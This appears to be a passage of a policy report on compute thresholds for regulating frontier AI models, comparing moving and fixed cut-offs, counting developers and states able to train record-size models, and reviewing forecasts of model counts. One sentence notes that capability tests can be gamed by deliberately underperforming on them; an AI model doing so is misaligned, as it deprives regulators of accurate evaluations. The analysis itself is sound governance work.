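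Much of the disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators want to learn from the first models to reach a new level or to cover every model with dangerous capabilities. For the first purpose, the threshold must rise with the largest training runs, and their paper suggests it could be set at a tenth of the largest known run. Covering every dangerous model requires a threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient, unless society adapts quickly enough to make older capabilities less dangerous.

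Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination. For that purpose, a threshold that is too low is easier to correct than one that is too high. The Commission learns about models above the threshold from their providers and can release them from the extra duties, but it has to discover models below the threshold itself and make the case for designating them. This favours keeping a fairly low threshold, but only if providers can contest it quickly. Otherwise, smaller developers would bear the full cost of compliance while they wait.

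The number of providers is a weak reason for raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, since about 15 developers is still within the range the code's drafters planned for. The number of models is a better reason, because each new model may need its own evaluation. In mid-2025, a threshold between 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have excluded many older models while keeping more of the strongest ones than 10^26 would have.

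## Counting developers close to the largest run

Four or five developers have probably trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but a fixed threshold can't show how many are keeping up with the leader. A moving threshold can, because it rises with the largest run to date:

cut-off = training compute of the largest run ÷ 10^d

Here d is the number of orders of magnitude between the cut-off and the largest run. If d is 1, the cut-off is a tenth of the largest run.

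### Three choices

The first choice is how close to the largest run a developer must be to count. The table applies three cutoffs to Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, on which the largest run is Grok 3's, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP (own count).

| Distance below the largest run | Cut-off, FLOP | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.45 × 10^26 | 2 | 2 |
| One order of magnitude | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 | 5 |
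| One and a half orders of magnitude | 1.45 × 10^25 | 19 | 9 |

These counts again exclude the eight OpenAI and Google models without a numerical estimate. Including them could change the number of developers only in the first row, from two to as many as four. Claude Opus 4 barely qualifies for that row, and its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 is little more than a guess. The number of developers within half an order of magnitude of the largest run is usually too small and too uncertain to be very useful.

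The second choice is which period the count covers. The five developers in the middle row are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Google qualifies only through Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which was 18 months old by then, and Meta only through Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. Counting only models released in the previous year with an estimate above the cut-off leaves Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro or another recent Google model probably passed the cut-off too, but no published estimate confirms it.

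The third choice is whether to keep counting older models that fall below the cut-off as it rises. The table drops them. Keeping those that were close enough to the largest run when they came out gives at least 12 developers in mid-2025 instead of five (own count). If a regulator dropped older models, a company could lose its obligations because a competitor trained a larger one.

### How many models have been close to the largest run

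Kumar and Manning counted the models released each year that were within one order of magnitude of the largest run. They found 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, or about 13 a year on average.

The variation probably reflects how far ahead the leading developer was each year. The largest model accounted for a much larger share of the year's training compute in 2020 and 2023 than in 2022, when many developers had caught up.

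Epoch AI gives a much lower historical figure, a median of three models a year trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Both counts come from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so different counting methods must explain most of the gap.

Most of the difference is probably due to the years covered. Epoch AI's data start in 2010. The median over the 15 years to 2024 could still be three even if 2020 to 2023 had exactly Kumar and Manning's counts, as long as at least eight of the other 11 years had three models or fewer. That is plausible, since a single model used 78% of the year's training compute in 2018, so at most two others could have used a tenth as much as it did (own arithmetic). Epoch AI also notes that the count rose rapidly from 2019 to 2024.

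Differences in how further-trained models are counted probably explain some of the rest. Epoch AI counts a model and its post-trained versions as one. The largest 2022 model in Kumar and Manning's data is Minerva, which Google made by training its earlier PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text. Epoch AI's rule would not count Minerva separately from PaLM. Counting several such versions of one large model separately could raise a year's total considerably.

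The choice of reference run could also affect the count. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP and released in January 2025 used well over a tenth of the compute of the largest run at the time, but less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run of 2025. Comparing two published counts therefore requires checking which reference run each one uses.

Kumar and Manning's counts are a better guide to the early 2020s than Epoch AI's fitted trend. The trend grows 11% a year and reaches 11 models in 2030, which implies about five in 2023, half of Kumar and Manning's figure (own arithmetic). But Epoch AI calls the trend weak, and a line fitted to data going back to 2010 can easily run below the latest points.

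All of these are counts of models. No one seems to have published a matching series for developers, and the number of developers would be lower in any year when one company released several large models.

### What Grok 3 did to the count

Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest known training run was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cut-off, a tenth of the largest run, was 5 × 10^24. Grok 3 raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. The table shows how this changed the number of developers counted, since older models below the new cut-off no longer qualify (own count). Where the table gives a range, the upper figure assumes that every model without a compute estimate meets the cut-off.

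| Date | Cut-off, FLOP | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before Grok 3 | 5 × 10^24 | at least 24 | at least 12 |
| Just after Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 2 to 6 | 2 or 3 |
| Mid-2025 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 6 to 14 | 5 |

The first row includes 11 of the 12 developers on the 10^25 list, all except Huawei, whose model came out later. It also includes Alibaba, whose Qwen2.5 72B was below 10^25 but above the lower cut-off. In the second row, only Grok 3 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra have estimates above the cut-off. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 joined them ten days after Grok 3, and models from Meta and Anthropic followed within about three months.

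None of the developers dropped from the count lost any chips or became worse at training models. The field would have seemed to concentrate dramatically during February and spread out again by June, mostly because of the timing of one release.

An error in the estimate of the largest run has the same effect, because it moves the cut-off for every model, whereas an error in any other estimate affects only that model. Some forum writers put Grok 3 at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a third lower than Epoch AI does. Using their figure lowers the mid-2025 cut-off to 3 × 10^25, doubles the model count to 12 and adds Z.ai as a sixth developer. Leaving out Grok 3 makes Claude Opus 4 the largest run and gives 18 models from nine developers (own count).

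Even a small change in the largest run can affect which developers count. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, raised the cut-off by less than 10%, to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is exactly the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so Google then had a model with a qualifying estimate only if the rule required "at least" a tenth of the largest run, rather than "more than" a tenth.

Go-playing programs caused a similar problem in older data. Google DeepMind used far more compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero than was usual for the time, most of it to simulate games. In 2024, Epoch AI left both systems out of its preferred trend for the largest runs because they distorted its estimate of growth. It estimated growth after 2018 at 4.2 times a year without them and 3.3 times with them. Excluding outliers is reasonable when estimating a trend, but it is a problem when counting developers close to the largest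 run, because that run may be one of the outliers.

### The count in autumn 2026

If Grok 4's training run is still the largest, the cut-off remains 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which all five large American laboratories have probably passed. If the largest run used 10^27 FLOP, the working figure here, the cut-off is 10^26 FLOP and four or five developers pass it, the same count as under California's fixed threshold. If the largest run used 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the top of the plausible range, the cut-off is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Only xAI has published estimates at that level, and the only other developer above it might be the one responsible for the unknown record run.

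The best estimate is therefore four or five developers, though the number could be as low as two. This matches the count from the fixed threshold only because a tenth of the largest run happens to be close to 10^26 in 2026.

The same cut-off can also be used to count the actors that could do a large enough run, whether or not they have done one. About 12 firms have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP needs 88,000 H100s for 100 days, so a firm that commits a quarter of its fleet needs a fleet of about 350,000 H100e. The five laboratories have that many. Microsoft would have just about enough if a tenth of its fleet serves its own models, and the Chinese firms' holdings are too uncertain to judge (own arithmetic). So more firms could probably get within a tenth of the leader than have done so.

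### Ranking models or measuring what they can do

A definition based on rank is much less sensitive to one large run, which is partly why Epoch AI defines frontier models as the top ten. It tried every cut-off from the top one to the top 20 and found fairly stable growth rates. Elsewhere, though, it defines the frontier as the top five.

Just before Grok 3's release, the ten largest models with compute estimates came from eight developers. Grok 3 displaced one of two models tied for tenth place, leaving seven or eight developers in the top ten (own count). Under the one-tenth rule, the release reduced the number of developers from at least 12 to two or three.

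A top-five rule always counts five models, however far the fifth is behind the first, so the gap between them is more informative. The fifth-largest model had 72% of the largest model's compute just before Grok 3 and 11% in mid-2025 (own arithmetic).

Capability is closer to what most people mean by the frontier. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, a few weeks after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6. At that rate, the 2.5-point gap equals about two months of progress (own arithmetic), and the two models' uncertainty intervals overlap.

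In the spring of 2025, the model with the most training compute came from xAI, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro set records for reasoning models, and neither has a numerical compute estimate. The first model in the same series of records, o1-mini, probably took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so a count based on compute would have left it out or misplaced it.

A capability cut-off works better for an analyst looking back than for a rule that has to apply before training starts. Heim and Koessler point out that no one can measure a model's capabilities until it exists, and that forecasts are unreliable. Developers could also choose favourable tests or deliberately do badly on them.

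### Whether a legal threshold should move

The United States has tried to regulate rapidly advancing computer technology before. In the 1990s it restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by operations per second. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to raise the limit repeatedly. The unit of measurement eventually became obsolete, and the controls were largely ineffective for several years.

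President Biden's 2023 order and the EU's AI Act both set a fixed compute threshold and told officials to update it. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically, tied to the compute of the largest model or to a tenth of it. They also read the AI Act as already aiming for a moving threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models. When they wrote in 2024, the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of the largest known run. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic).

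The main advantage of a threshold that moves with the largest run is that it keeps a regulator's caseload stable. Kumar and Manning's count varied by a factor of less than three over four years, while a cumulative count above a fixed threshold can only grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international institutions, says that its threshold of 10^26 FLOP should rise so that it affects only a few systems. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that linking the threshold to the largest runs may keep the number of regulated models manageable. Cohere also suggests dynamic thresholds, though it would benefit from them as a developer of smaller models.

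There is also a safety argument for watching the newest models, because the largest ones are the most likely to have abilities that no one has seen before. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on such models, mentions that some of its authors prefer a definition covering only development that goes beyond existing systems, for example by using more training compute than any deployed model. This is the strictest possible moving threshold, and on the public record it would have covered only four models from March 2023 to July 2025: GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Grok 3 and Grok 4 (own count).

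The case against a moving rule is that a model doesn't become safer when someone trains a larger one. When Grok 3 came out, GPT-4o, trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, fell below the one-tenth cut-off, though its abilities and users hadn't changed. A threshold meant to identify models with a fixed level of ability has to fall as training becomes more efficient.

An early version of California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, tried to do this. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model trained with enough compute to be expected to match a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a 2026 model would need only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match it. Epoch AI cites a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which gives a figure between 3.6 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The one-tenth cut-off rose tenfold from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Grok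 4 (own arithmetic). The two thresholds move in opposite directions, so averaging them makes little sense.

As the cut-off rises, it also excludes more models that can become more capable by using extra compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, may outperform a system pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP while staying below that threshold.

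Another objection is that developers can't know the cut-off in advance. *Frontier AI Regulation* says a developer should be able to tell before training whether a rule will apply. Under a moving threshold, that depends on the size of a competitor's run, which may be secret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, was far above the cut-off throughout its training but below it at release, because Grok 3 had come out a week earlier and raised the cut-off.

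This objection is weaker than it looks. The largest run to date can't shrink, so the cut-off can only rise unless someone revises the record downwards. Without such a revision, a model that is below the cut-off when training starts will still be below it at release, provided it stays at its planned size. A developer might prepare for duties that end up not applying, but it wouldn't face duties it hadn't expected. A regulator could remove most of the remaining uncertainty by announcing the cut-off once a year.

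The regulator would still need a reliable figure for the largest run, and public evidence is no longer enough to establish one. Developers would have to report their training compute in confidence, including for models below the threshold that might later be disputed. Without an automatic formula, the regulator would also have to update the threshold quickly. US agencies usually need several months to several years to change a regulation. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be only a fiftieth of it after a year's delay (own arithmetic).

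A moving threshold is therefore a sensible way to choose which new models a regulator should spend its limited time on, but it works poorly for deciding when an existing model no longer needs attention. A rule could keep duties in place for models covered at release and lift them only after an evaluation. The regulator's caseload would then grow with the number of older models still in use, making it less stable, and stability was part of the moving rule's appeal.

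## Counting states

The five developers within a factor of ten of the largest run in mid-2025 are all American companies. Other states may have enough chips for such a run, but the number depends on how one assigns chips to states. A territorial count includes every state with enough chips inside its borders, whoever owns them. An ownership count includes every state whose companies own enough, wherever they keep them. A government count includes only states whose own agencies or public research centres control a large enough machine.

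The same chips can count towards different states, depending on whether they are counted by location or by owner. Tencent, for example, reportedly leases chips from Oracle in South-East Asia. A count by location assigns these chips to the host country, and a count by owner assigns them to the United States. Neither assigns them to China, although a Chinese company uses them.

Each count suits a different purpose. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, counts by territory, because a state's laws apply most directly to data centres within its jurisdiction. Ownership is a better guide to who will decide what the chips do in a few years. The government count shows which states could train a large model without asking a company for chips.

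### How the world's compute is divided

In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States had about 75% of AI cluster performance in March 2025 and China had 15%. The table compares these shares with later estimates. Two come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI. Another comes from customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The EU figure in the first row and ChinaTalk's percentage are this report's own calculations.

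| Estimate | Date | US | China | Europe | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 5% (EU) | 16-bit speed of known clusters, by location |
| Epoch AI, ownership | End of 2025 | Over 70% for five firms alone | Just over 5% | – | H100e, by the owner's headquarters |
| Epoch AI, customs records | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | – | Where new compute ended up, including chips made in China |
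| ChinaTalk | 2026 | – | 14% | – | H100e available to Chinese users, including smuggled and rented chips |
| Europe 2031 | 2026 | – | 11% | 5% | Electrical power of AI compute |

The estimates in the first two rows measure different things, so the drop in China's share from 15% to 5% isn't a trend. The first estimate covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, so a few unreported sites could change the shares. It also compares clusters by 16-bit speed, by which the American ones are 4.8 times as powerful as the Chinese ones. In H100e, the same American clusters total 850,000 and the Chinese ones 110,000, a ratio of 7.7 (own arithmetic). The ratio is probably higher in H100e because a chip without an 8-bit mode counts for half as much.

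Chinese clusters are also harder to find. In 2022, Chinese owners stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. When the Federal Reserve (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on clusters, it treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of its chart of planned capacity.

The ownership estimate of 5% is also low because it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of sales in China. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100e through 2025, or about a third of China's compute. ChinaTalk adds rented chips and arrives at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion article estimated how much compute Chinese models need for training and for serving users, and got nearly the same number. Even so,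 ChinaTalk is confident only that it is within an order of magnitude of the true figure.

China's share depends heavily on the unit. It is 11% by electrical power but about 5% in H100e, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Counting chips overstates its compute even more. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter that relays Epoch AI's customs analysis, gives China 18% of the chips and less than 10% of the compute. Many of those chips are H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with high memory bandwidth but about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers legally bought 1.5 million H20s. These make up nearly half of the H100e that China has legally imported. A training run that needs 29,000 H100s would need about 195,000 H20s (own arithmetic).

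China nevertheless has enough chips on its territory for a run of 10^26 FLOP, even without Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on the company's own Ascend chips. In August 2026 the site had about 81,000 H100e, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could complete 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. Software for Chinese chips is less mature than Nvidia's, so utilisation may be lower, but even at 15% the run would take 96 days. A run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would take six months at 40% (own arithmetic).

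The United States received 60 to 63% of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill, and its share rose to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An average since 2022 therefore understates its share of the newest chips, which are the most useful for a record-size training run.

Europe's 5% also overstates what European companies own. American hyperscalers control 35% of European computing capacity and nearly half of the planned additions, according to Allianz Trade's *AI is rewiring global trade*. Those figures cover data centres in general, so the American share of Europe's AI chips could be higher or lower. Most of Europe's AI compute is in the Nordic countries, so a count by territory may include Norway before larger economies.

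Published comparisons of countries often count sites instead of chips. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, but most data centres hold few AI chips or none. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites University of Oxford research finding that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, which also draws on Oxford research, restates this as control of 90% of "global computing power". The same article counts 87 hubs for American companies and 39 for Chinese companies, a ratio of about two to one. Measured by H100e owned, the ratio is at least 13 to one (own arithmetic).

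Counting planned clusters as real ones causes even larger errors. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credits the United States with 39.7 million H100e, about twice as much as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The report used Epoch AI's dataset of clusters, which includes planned systems, and apparently added these to the ones already running.

### Public machines as training sites

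Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. In the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* data, their share of total performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025, while the private share rose from under 40% to about 80%. Each year, the leading public machines became 1.9 times as powerful, and the leading private machines became 2.7 times as powerful.

The true public share is probably much smaller than 15%, because governments publicise their machines and companies often don't. If the dataset included every public machine but only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, the public share would be 1.5 to 3% (own arithmetic).

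A few public machines are still large enough for a serious training run. The table shows how long each would take if it ran nothing else, assuming 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic (own calculation).

| Machine | Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | Days for 10^25 | Days for 10^26 | Days for 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 4.4 × 10^19 | 7 | 66 | 332 |
| JUPITER, Germany | 2.0 × 10^19 | 14 | 145 | 723 |
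| Frontier, United States | 1.4 × 10^19 | 20 | 201 | 1,005 |
| ABCI 3.0, Japan | 6.1 × 10^18 | 48 | 477 | 2,387 |
| Sunway OceanLight, China | 6.0 × 10^18 | 49 | 486 | 2,432 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 5.4 × 10^18 | 54 | 537 | 2,685 |

Every machine in the table could train a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under two months. Only El Capitan could reach 10^26 FLOP within 100 days. JUPITER and Frontier would need five to seven months, which is still within the roughly nine months that a training run can sensibly last. No machine in the table could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in that time.

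El Capitan, a government supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is 22% as fast as xAI's Colossus was in March 2025. It cost about $600 million, and Colossus cost about $7 billion. El Capitan and Frontier both use AMD chips, and SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful than the H100 for large-scale training despite its better specifications. At 20% utilisation, El Capitan would need 133 days to perform 10^26 FLOP (own arithmetic), so its place above that level is uncertain.

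JUPITER's entry depends on the specification used. The machine has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to EuroHPC JU (2025), the European body that co-owns it. Each GH200 includes a processor of the H100 generation, so multiplying the chip count by the H100's speed gives 122 days for 10^26 FLOP. Slides on the website of ECMWF, Europe's weather-forecasting centre, give JUPITER 40 × 10^18 8-bit operations a second, 16% less than 24,000 H100s would have. The table uses half that speed. EuroHPC JU also advertises a figure twice as high, probably the sparse speed, which would wrongly halve the estimated training time.

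The chips also don't all work all the time. cloudmagazin (2025) reports that 22,000 of JUPITER's chips were running in the system's June 2025 benchmark, and that the operators had to improve the cooling because the system ran too hot. With 22,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 158 days (own calculation).

Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 GH200s, and ABCI 3.0, owned by a Japanese state research institute, has 6,128 H200s. Sunway OceanLight is the hardest to judge because its roughly 108,000 processors are mainly general-purpose and little information about the system is public.

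Rankings of scientific supercomputers are a poor guide to AI training capacity. The Top500 tests machines on 64-bit arithmetic, where Japan's Fugaku comes close to Microsoft's Eagle. But Fugaku has no GPUs, and at the low precision used in AI it has about a seventh of Eagle's speed (own calculation).

Devoting a public machine to one training run would also be politically difficult. On JUPITER, 33 flagship science projects (18 German and 15 European) would have to wait five months while a 10^26 FLOP model trained. A government is more likely to accept the two-week wait for a 10^25 FLOP model.

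The United States may soon have a much larger public machine. In October 2025 its Department of Energy announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Blackwell chips to be built with Nvidia and Oracle. At 2.5 H100e per chip, it could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 58 days (own arithmetic). Whether Solstice would count as government compute depends on how the department and the two companies divide its use.

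### National programmes

Many governments are now paying for AI compute or attracting companies that will build it. GZERO Media cites an estimate by the think tank CNAS that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. The largest announcements are for gigawatts of capacity. Europe 2031 lists projects of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates and three projects totalling 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. India has announced 5 gigawatts and South Korea 4.

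In a count by territory, even one of these projects would give its host state more compute than the largest known training run needed. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI expects the first stage of a site in Abu Dhabi to supply 253,000 H100e from 200 megawatts. At that ratio, a 100-day run would need 23 megawatts for 10^26 FLOP and about 116 megawatts for 5 × 10^26 (own arithmetic). But announced capacity is a poor guide to current capacity, and in November 2026 Epoch AI still listed no compute in operation at Stargate UAE.

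The table shows how long one part of each programme would take to complete 10^26 FLOP, on the same assumptions as before (own arithmetic). Each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e. India's mixed chips are assumed to be as fast as H100s, and the EU's chips are assumed to be Blackwells.

| Programme | Size | Status | Days for 10^26 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: Stargate UAE, first stage | 253,000 H100e | Expected in December 2026 | 12 | G42 probably owns the chips, OpenAI uses them |
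| Saudi Arabia: one site of 1 gigawatt | About 1.3 million H100e | Announced | 2 | Depends on the contracts |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 chips | Available in 2025 | 77 | Private providers, with state subsidies |
| South Korea: government part of a deal with Nvidia | Up to 50,000 Blackwells | Announced in October 2025 | 23 | Government and domestic cloud companies |
| Japan: ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 H200s | Operating since 2025 | 477 | State research institute |
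| EU: one planned "gigafactory" | About 100,000 chips | Planned | 12 | Public-private partnership |

Stargate UAE shows that a site's location can be a poor guide to who controls it. The chips will be in Abu Dhabi and will probably belong to G42, an Emirati company chaired by the country's national security adviser, but OpenAI will use them. Counting by territory would assign the site to the UAE, and counting by ownership probably would too. Yet the UAE government couldn't train a model there without taking capacity from OpenAI, and it could take that capacity only once because new chips need American export permission.

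That permission may also limit the site's growth. Epoch AI projects 2.0 million H100e by early 2028, but reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 advanced chips a year. If each chip supplies 2.5 H100e, one year's allowance roughly covers the first stage, and the rest would take seven more years (own arithmetic). To meet the projection, the site would need much faster chips, a larger allowance or both. Epoch AI also based its opening date for the first stage on satellite images that were a year old by November 2026.

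Saudi Arabia has similar arrangements. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) lists an AI zone that Amazon's cloud business is developing with HUMAIN, a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Outsiders would need to see the contract to know how many of the zone's chips HUMAIN could use for its own models.

India's programme has chips in operation, but the government subsidises access to them rather than owning them. They are spread among many private providers, so no single training run could use them all, and the 77 days in the table is theoretical. South Korea's government also plans to place some of its chips with private cloud companies. Of the programmes in the table, only Japan's clearly consists of working chips under state control, and it is by far the smallest.

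The EU's planned gigafactories could change its position more than JUPITER did. The European Commission has proposed up to five, each with about 100,000 chips. If the chips were Blackwells, one gigafactory could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in about 58 days (own arithmetic). Companies would share the cost and presumably the use. Private projects will probably add more compute. Europe 2031 forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of AI data centres in Europe by 2031, up from about 2 at the end of 2026, though its database includes announced sites that may never be built.

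### The three counts

The territorial count includes a state if the chips within its borders add up to the number needed for a 100-day run, which is 2,900 H100s at 10^25 FLOP, 29,000 at 10^26 and 146,000 for a run the size of Grok 4's. This test is generous because the chips may belong to dozens of owners at unconnected sites. The ownership count requires one company to own at least twice that number, so that the run uses no more than half its fleet. The government count requires a public machine that could complete the run in 100 days with no other users.

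The Oxford research cited by ITU found that 32 countries host the kind of data centres that advanced AI development needs, while more than 150 have none. Some of the 32 may have too few chips even for 10^25 FLOP, but the world's stock has grown so fast since that research that other countries have probably joined the list. If the United States and China have 82% of the world's compute, all other states shared about 3.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. At most 24 of them could have had the 146,000 each needed for larger runs (own arithmetic). The real number must be much lower because the chips are unevenly spread.

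Ownership is the hardest to count beyond the two largest holders. By this report's count, companies from four states had trained a model with at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025: the United States, China, France (Mistral) and Saudi Arabia (Aramco). These companies may have rented the chips, and companies elsewhere probably own enough chips to train such a model but haven't done so. To train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a Chinese company would need about 6% of the compute that Chinese firms officially own, and several probably have that much. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 29%, which one firm could plausibly own, though this is unproven. G42 would come close to having enough for a run of that size with the first stage of Stargate UAE.

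The five states in the table of public machines qualify at 10^25 FLOP. Switzerland, Italy, Finland and Spain probably do too, since they also run public machines with thousands of AI chips. Only the United States qualifies at 10^26, through El Capitan, though Germany does too if training runs can last five months. A secret Chinese machine could change either of the higher counts. Those counts could also change if state-controlled companies such as Aramco, HUMAIN and China's large telecom companies are counted as part of their governments.

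The table gives estimates for autumn 2026. "Medium" means the true number is probably within the range or one away from it, and "low" means it could easily be further off.

| Count | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with enough chips on their territory | 25–35 (low) | 10–20 (low) | 5–10, including the US and China (low) |
| States with a company that owns enough | 8–15 (low) | 2–6, including the US and probably China (medium) | 1–2: the US and perhaps China (medium) |
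| States whose government controls enough | 5–10 (medium) | 1: the US (medium) | 0, or 1 if Solstice is running and counts (medium) |

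## Forecasting how the counts will grow

Kumar and Manning published a forecast in April 2025 of how many AI models will exceed a given amount of training compute, and Epoch AI published another a month later. Neither forecast covers how many developers or states will train those models, so estimating the number of actors requires a further assumption.

Kumar and Manning start with the compute available for training and calculate how many models it could produce. Epoch AI starts with the size of the largest run and the number of models, then adds up the compute as a check. Both forecasts draw on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

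### Dividing a budget of compute

Kumar and Manning first estimate how fast the compute used for AI will grow. Training compute in the database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. Romeo Dean's forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* has compute for all AI work growing 3.4-fold a year, because there will be more and better chips and a larger share of them will be in use. Kumar and Manning use a weighted average of the two figures, 4.1-fold a year. They give Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one, a choice they call subjective.

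They then assign 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and serving users.

The third step sets the largest model share, the fraction of a year's training compute that the largest run uses. Kumar and Manning draw it at random between 5% and 50%, with a median of about 16% (own arithmetic). They favour low values because they expect more developers to reach the largest scale. Their examples of newcomers are xAI, Mistral and Inflection, though Microsoft had already hired most of Inflection's staff.

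Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. If x is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, the share of compute that goes to models of size x or smaller is

A(x) = x^k

The simulation draws k between 0.9 and 1.1, based on past data. With k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten get 9%, and so on. The simulation then picks models of suitable sizes until each group has used up its compute, and repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times.

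For k = 1, dividing the compute at each size by the size gives a short formula for a year's new models (own derivation):

number of models larger than x = ln(1/x) ÷ largest model share

Released models used a total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. If that total grows 4.1 times a year, it will reach 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026, and the largest run, at 16% of the total, would use about 1.5 × 10^27. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about one fifteenth of that run, so the formula gives 17 new models above the threshold in 2026 (own arithmetic). Kumar and Manning's published median count also rises by 17 that year, from 7 to 24.

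The table gives their medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first three rows are running totals at the end of each year, and the last row counts only that year's releases.

| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
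| Within one order of magnitude of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

### Sampling models below a projected record

Epoch AI first projects the largest run of each year:

largest run = investment × FLOP/s per dollar × run length

Investment is the cost of buying the cluster, about $3 billion at the start of 2025. That buys 88,000 H100s at roughly $34,000 each, including their share of servers and networking. At the speed Epoch AI assumes, these chips perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (own arithmetic), which is close to the estimate for Grok 3. FLOP/s per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and run length grows slowly from 100 days.

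The next step uses past models to project how far other models will fall below a given year's largest training run. Epoch AI measures how far the training compute of each notable model from 2010 to 2024 was above or below the trend for its date, and rescales these distances so that the highest matches the largest run. It then adjusts the upper end of the distribution so that a chosen number of models fall within a factor of ten of that run. Finally, it draws as many models from the distribution as it expects developers to release that year, and counts those above each compute threshold.

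Epoch AI varies three of the inputs to make three scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
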